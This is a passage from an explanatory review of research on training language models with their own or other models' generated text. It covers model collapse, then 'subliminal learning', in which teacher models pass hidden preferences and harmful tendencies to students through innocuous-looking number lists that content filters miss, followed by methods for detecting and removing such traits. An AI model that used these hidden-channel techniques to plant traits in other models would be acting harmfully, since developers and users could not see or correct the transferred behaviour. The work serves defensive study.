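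With 100 samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, which leaves about 37% after 100 rounds. A few runs in which the variance stays high pull this average up, and the median run keeps about 13%. With 10,000 samples, the expected variance is still 99% of the original after 100 rounds. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias in each estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually.

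Sampling settings can narrow a model much faster, however large the sample. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at temperature 0.5 raised the first token's probability to 0.845. If each new model perfectly learns the distribution of samples drawn at this temperature, that probability reaches 0.967 after two rounds and 0.999 after three. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that tight truncation has a similar effect. A setting that helps when used once, as in Apple's experiment, may therefore do harm over repeated rounds.

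### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every 64-token passage and used the continuations to train the next generation. Each generation started from a pre-trained model. Over the generations, the models got worse at predicting real text, though they stayed better than the model before any fine-tuning. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round and also trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

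The models generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random. The experiment therefore combined finite samples with a strong bias toward common wording.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that new data usually adds to old data instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, the loss on stories like the originals rose. When they added each generation's stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Because the original stories were also generated by models, the experiment tested whether models drift from their starting data, not from human writing.

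They also worked out the effect in linear regression. If *E*₁ is the first model's error, the error of the *n*th model is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1 \qquad\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

When data accumulate, the batch added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise shifts the fitted model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The table shows the error as a multiple of *E*₁. In the middle column, the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output.

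| Model number | Replace the data | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger set of generated data slows the growth in error, but the error stays below a limit only if the earlier data is kept. Even then, it can end up 64% higher than the first model's. In a similar test with images of faces, models trained on the accumulated data preserved the main differences between faces but lost details such as glasses.

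### What has changed since 2024

Later work suggests that accumulating data helps less than it first appeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a study by Kazdan and colleagues in which the final model was worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model's error can stay below a limit even if it stops falling. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data prevents collapse but small fixed shares do not, and how much is enough remains an open question.

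Some of the fastest collapses may have come from a fault in the sampling setup. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text, restarting from the original weights each round. They generated the text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If all the requests in a batch share one random seed, they get the same random numbers at the same step, so the same words turn up in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those words more likely, and reusing the seed in the next round favours them again.

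When Liu and Han reused a seed, the share of unique four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's text fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. The share ended at about 0.95 when they changed the shared seed each round, and it stayed above 0.99 when every request had its own seed. Seven of the eight models lost variety quickly with the reused seed, and none of those seven did with separate seeds. Liu and Han also found signs of the same fault in data released with a peer-reviewed study of Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

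Separate seeds did not fully prevent collapse. Five models still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations, although their wording stayed varied. A shared seed also can't explain the 2024 result from Shumailov and colleagues, who generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random draws.

### Why do self-training experiments disagree?

Some teams report that models improve by training on their own text, and others report collapse. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two groups run different experiments. Studies that find improvement usually take a strong model, design the prompts and filters carefully, and test the model on tasks. Those that find collapse usually let a tiny model write freely and measure how well it predicts its original training text.

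To separate these factors, Nakamura and colleagues combined strong models, the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, with a simple way of generating text. In each round, they had the model generate a billion tokens, either without a prompt or from the first few tokens of a real document, and then trained it on that text. The next round continued from the resulting weights. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

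| Model and opening text | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Each drop is small, but the average fell in every round of all six series, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline. After three rounds, the models also predicted their original training text less well. Weak models and the choice of test therefore can't fully explain why other teams found collapse.

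Keeping only the middle third of the texts by perplexity left the smaller model at 59.9 after one round, avoiding the loss but producing no gain. Differences in the variety of the text didn't explain the decline either. Quality may matter more, as GPT-4o preferred real text to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after the first round and 98% after the third.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains come from outside information brought in by the people who design the process. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not test a designed process themselves. Their explanation fits rejection sampling well, because the verifier supplies such information, but it fits Apple's experiment with unchecked responses only if the choice of problems and sampling settings counts as outside information.

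### Restarting from the base model or continuing

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared starting each generation from the original weights with starting it from the previous generation's weights. They trained OPT-125M for 50 generations on its own continuations of 1,000 passages from software documentation, with no real text in the training data. To measure variety, they converted the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts into 384-dimensional vectors and calculated the logarithm of the volume the vectors span.

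This measure fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the base model, and by 1,537 when each continued from the previous one. The vectors' spread, averaged over the 384 dimensions, shrank by about a third with restarting and about 98% with continuing. The continuing model's decline sped up after about 20 generations. A more conservative measure barely showed that decline, but counts of repeated phrases confirmed that the continuing model had become much more repetitive.

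The continuing model also trained for longer. By the end, it had made 250 passes over generated text, while each restarted model had made five. Some of the damage may therefore come from prolonged training on text based on the same 1,000 passages. Restarting removes both problems but discards anything useful the model learned in earlier rounds, except what the generated text retains.

### Code models that review their own code

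A check can also be repeated every round. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models for five rounds, each time on 5,000 programs that the current model had written. They compared using no filter with using each of four filters. Two were external checks, one testing whether the program compiled and the other rejecting short or repetitive code. In the other two, the model judged its own programs and kept either the quarter it found most probable or the quarter it most strongly rated "good" rather than "bad".

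The table gives the percentage of correct programs on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. For each type of filter, it shows the version that ended with the higher HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before training | No filter | External check | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
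| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting score, and no filter was consistently best. Self-judgement gave the best HumanEval+ scores for three of the four models, but two models scored highest on MBPP+ with no filter.

Song and colleagues show how self-judgement can stop working. If the model writes program *c* for problem *x* with probability *p*(*c* | *x*), and the judge accepts it with probability *r*(*x*, *c*), the accepted programs have the distribution

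$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c')}$$

If the judge is equally likely to accept any response the model writes to a problem, *r* cancels and *q* equals *p*, so the filter has no effect. The models in the experiment always rejected three quarters of their programs, but if their ratings were unrelated to correctness, this would be no better than rejecting programs at random. Qwen2.5-Coder rated its own code higher as its test scores fell. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs it accepted would run, compared with 33.4% of unfiltered programs.

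With the compile check, 89.8% of the accepted programs would run, but the model still got much worse. A program can compile without solving the problem. In a separate test, adding 5% of newly verified programs to the filtered set did not help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% with the filter alone and 36% with no filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, but their results show only that these checks were not enough. They did not test whether running each program against unit tests would stop the decline.

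### Does this apply to a single round of fine-tuning?

These errors have little chance to build up in one round. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, training on a billion tokens of unchecked text lowered the average score by 0.1 to 1.3 points in the first round. Their setup was also a harsher test than ordinary SFT, where prompts usually ask for something specific and a verifier often removes bad responses. Starting from the pre-trained weights works somewhat like keeping the original data, because the weights still hold much of what the model learned from human text. This protection weakens if training on generated text goes on long enough to cause forgetting. A single round can still damage a model's reasoning or teach it to guess, but those problems don't depend on repetition.

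The closest match in practice would be a developer who keeps training the same weights on the model's own answers to a small, fixed set of prompts, with no reliable check and no human text. Low temperatures and reused random seeds would worsen the problem. Many real training loops avoid at least one of these conditions. For example, STaR restarted from the original model each round and used an answer key, and K2-Horizon's developers used more than one generator. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the training set as the standard precaution and cites evidence that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

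Pre-training on web pages also feeds generated text back into models, but more slowly. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, report that AI now writes as many newly published articles as people do. Older human text remains available, so this is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, but future models will be pre-trained on a smaller share of human text.

Models that search the web can come to give less varied answers even without further training. Druck and Smith had models answer questions using online sources, turned some of the answers into articles, and added those articles to the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

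## What unintended traits pass from the generator to the trained model?

A model told to love owls can pass that preference to a student model trained on lists of numbers it wrote, even though the lists never mention owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student acquires a trait from responses whose content is unrelated to it.

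Other groups have repeated the result but disagree about when it occurs. The effect is usually strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same model, so it matters when choosing a generator.

### The number experiment

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes and repeats the design. The teacher is an ordinary model with a sentence such as "You love owls" in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Given a few random numbers, it continues the list with up to ten more. A program discards every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the sentence about owls, trains on the remaining lists with ordinary SFT, and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

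Training on numbers might by itself change a model's answers, so a control student trains on numbers that the same model wrote with no added preference.

In the repeat experiment, each Qwen2.5-7B student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. Students whose teachers preferred eagles, pandas or phoenixes named that animal more often than the control student did, but those whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named it less often. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. The student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of responses, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

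Harmful traits can pass in the same way. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies wrote harmful responses, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations. Nature Asia adds that the preferences in the study were simple, and that nobody yet knows how more complex traits transfer.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) also found the effect with more ordinary training data, including mathematical reasoning, common-sense reasoning and news summaries. With the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

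### Why shared weights can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. A simplified version uses squared error. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. On the training prompts, its outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. One gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

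$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's gradient step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step also moves the student towards that trait.

An invented model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its number score is *a* + *b* and its owl score is *a*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 0.4, which also raises its number score to 0.4. A student that is trained only to match the teacher's number score raises both weights by 0.2, so its owl score rises to 0.2. If the owl score were *a* − *b* instead, the same student training would leave it at zero.

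The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, or very nearly, and that the student takes a single small step. The training data must also reveal some difference between the two models, since otherwise *J*δ is zero. The theorem does not predict how strong the trait will become. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may no longer point towards the teacher once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights.

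Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no meaning, trained a teacher on the digits, and trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing gives 10%. The cosine between its training gradient and the gradient for learning digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs equally well.

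### How a list of numbers can hold a preference

The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because such a teacher has the same weights as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It shows that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats when asked about animals, and it slightly shifts which numbers the model picks when writing numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those shifts ends up with a similar vector, so its answers about animals change too.

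Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired preferences for the ones whose vectors could change the untrained model's stated preference (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vectors did not change the untrained model's stated preference, and students did not acquire the preference either.

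The text may contain evidence of a teacher's trait in only a few places. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues that compared teachers with different preferences, each always choosing its most likely token. The teachers' lists differed only at scattered positions, called divergence tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss largely stopped the preferences from transferring.

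### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments train with LoRA, which adds small matrices whose rank sets how many independent directions of change they can express. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of responses. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced no transfer, and Blank and colleagues also found none with this method.

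Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and discarded any model that had become incoherent. With 10,000 examples, low-rank models now acquired the trait, but models trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning still didn't. With 250,000 examples, models at every LoRA rank acquired it, and full fine-tuning approached their level as its data grew to a million examples. Repeating the original 10,000 examples 40 times did less to transfer the trait than two passes over 25,800 different examples.

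So "artefact" is too strong, because LoRA isn't necessary for the transfer. It does let a model acquire the trait from far less data, for reasons Feng can't yet explain. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, and needed a much higher learning rate than usual.

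Feng found two further reasons why an experiment might miss the effect. Blank and colleagues had reused one random seed for all of their roughly 30,000 requests, which made the number lists less varied. Liu and Han found the same kind of fault in experiments on model collapse. In one run with full fine-tuning, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the model almost never output "cat" for the first thousand steps, probably because truncation removed the word until its probability was high enough.

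The student that named wolves in 50.4% of responses did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt used in its training. This result doesn't depend on the learning rate dispute, and it means a developer who tests a student under one system prompt could overlook a trait that appears under another.

### Why do some models show almost nothing?

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe and found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. The learning rate can determine whether a trait transfers at all, so the Ministral result might change with tuning or more data.

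The choice of test also affects whether researchers detect transfer. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1 when they counted how often it named an animal. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured changes in the probability of each answer and found consistent patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and in a model from Mistral, the company that makes Ministral. A probability can rise a lot and still be too small to show up in a few thousand samples.

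Some differences between tasks remain unexplained. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the preference transferred more strongly through single-digit lists than three-digit ones, although they had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for variation. Transfer was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, which tested a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions, reports transfer in seven of eight models, ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

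### Are shared starting weights required?

Tang and colleagues separated several things that two copies of a model have in common. They used sets of small models that shared their random initial weights, the order of their pre-training text, both or neither. Using many different settings, they trained students on numbers from teachers that favored a particular animal. The table gives the share of students whose probability for that animal was higher than in any control run, and the median gain among those students.

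| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |
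| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

For Pythia models that shared neither property, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of students above every control, so transfer between different models is real but usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia also came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability, but this was hardly a problem in OLMo.

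The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer to begin and doesn't rule out transfer in other cases, so these results are consistent with it. Only the two same-model rows meet the condition, because the weights of models that share a random initialization have diverged by the end of pre-training.

It is less clear why traits pass between different models. One clue is that Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists. With the random numbers, 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar human text may share some associations between particular numbers and particular animals. In the larger chat models that Cloud and Schrodi's teams studied, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so order or context must matter more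 in those models.

A model's ability to pass on a trait as a teacher is also separate from its ability to acquire one as a student. At some points in pre-training, a Pythia model could pass on a preference but hardly acquire one. Ministral's result could come from a weakness in either ability, and pairing it with other models in both roles could show which.

### Traits that resemble the teacher's

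A student may also acquire a trait that is close to the teacher's but not identical. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers 30 different preferences in each of several categories and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 possible answers. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

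If training had changed the 30 answers at random, another answer would have come first in about 870 cases, so that figure means the teacher's trait came first far more often than chance would predict. The better evidence is that gains were larger within groups of similar traits, such as shades of one colour or cities in one region, in all 30 combinations of model, data and training method. A developer who checks only for the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss a related one.

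### What this means for choosing a generator

Models related to the target model use wording that is familiar to it, but some of them also pass on hidden traits most readily. A larger model from the same family has its own weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in Tang and colleagues' experiment Pythia models of different sizes transferred little more than unrelated models did. The most closely related models are specialists trained from the target model's own checkpoint, like the teachers NVIDIA used. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B each helped to predict the other version's text too, which suggests that two models with a common base remain similar enough for a trait to pass between them.

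A model that generates its own training data can also pass on a trait if the developer adds text to the prompt for generation and removes that text before training. The number experiment works this way, as do methods that show the model a hint or a reference answer. A persona or a strongly worded instruction in the generation prompt might affect more than the responses it was meant for.

Checking whether answers are correct does little to prevent this transfer, because a right answer can contain the same small shifts in word choice as a wrong one. Having the student write the text itself doesn't help much either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students trained on their own samples picked up harmful tendencies from a teacher that only scored each token. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer even when a judge model gives each of the student's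 responses a single score. Removing the difference in scores between judges with and without the trait eliminated the transfer.

An unrelated teacher may be no less likely to pass on its traits when the student trains on soft targets. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and match a bear-loving teacher's probabilities at each token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them it passed more strongly than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. Much of the signal was easy to see in the teacher's probabilities, which favoured "bear" and related words even though the text mentioned no bears. A developer who filters only the text will miss this signal. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

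An unrelated generator that supplies only text reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Preferences can also pass between model families when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

### Finding a hidden trait

Hu, Koyejo and Potts try to recover the prompt behind a set of responses with SALVE, a method that searches for a readable system prompt that makes the responses most probable under the original model. In 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal 18 times. Most standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE could also find the trait in data that had no effect on the student, so a developer could use it before training. The main tests covered only these four animals and only teachers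 that got their trait from a prompt. SALVE might miss a trait that is hard to put into words.

Egan and colleagues instead look for the trait in the student's weights, without knowing what it is. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and a copy of the base model trains on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If *Δ̄* is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

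$$S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

This divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 1, 2 and 6 along the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, but the trait's ratio is 150 and the skill's is about 0.6.

Exaggerating the estimated direction revealed the trait by making the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a suitable amount of the direction removed the preference and preserved performance on the tasks. Egan and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, and it can miss a trait that only some of the datasets pass on.

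*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also identifies traits from the student's LoRA weights by comparing those weights with directions for individual words in the base model.

### Removing it

A developer could try to delete the training text responsible for a trait. Weckbecker and colleagues scored each token by its estimated influence on the trait. For a dog preference in Qwen2.5-3B, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced as strong a preference as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for an elephant preference, and removing whole responses instead of single tokens had almost no effect in OLMo 3 7B. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide, but finding them requires other teachers with different traits to compare. Both approaches also require the developer to know which trait to look for.

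Forbidding the teacher to use suspicious tokens can make it overuse others instead. In *A balloon effect* (2026), Kim and Choi banned whichever character a teacher overused most, and it began to overuse another in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format. Their widest ban, though, cut the transfer of the trait to a student to a quarter of its original level. Altering the small part of the teacher's network that put the trait into its output halved the transfer, and the teacher could still write ordinary numbers.

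Another way to limit the transfer is to penalize the student for moving away from its starting point, much as Kaplan and colleagues did to reduce forgetting. An earlier study found that such a penalty, gradually reduced to zero, suppressed the transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the penalty only delayed the transfer, and the student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the penalty.
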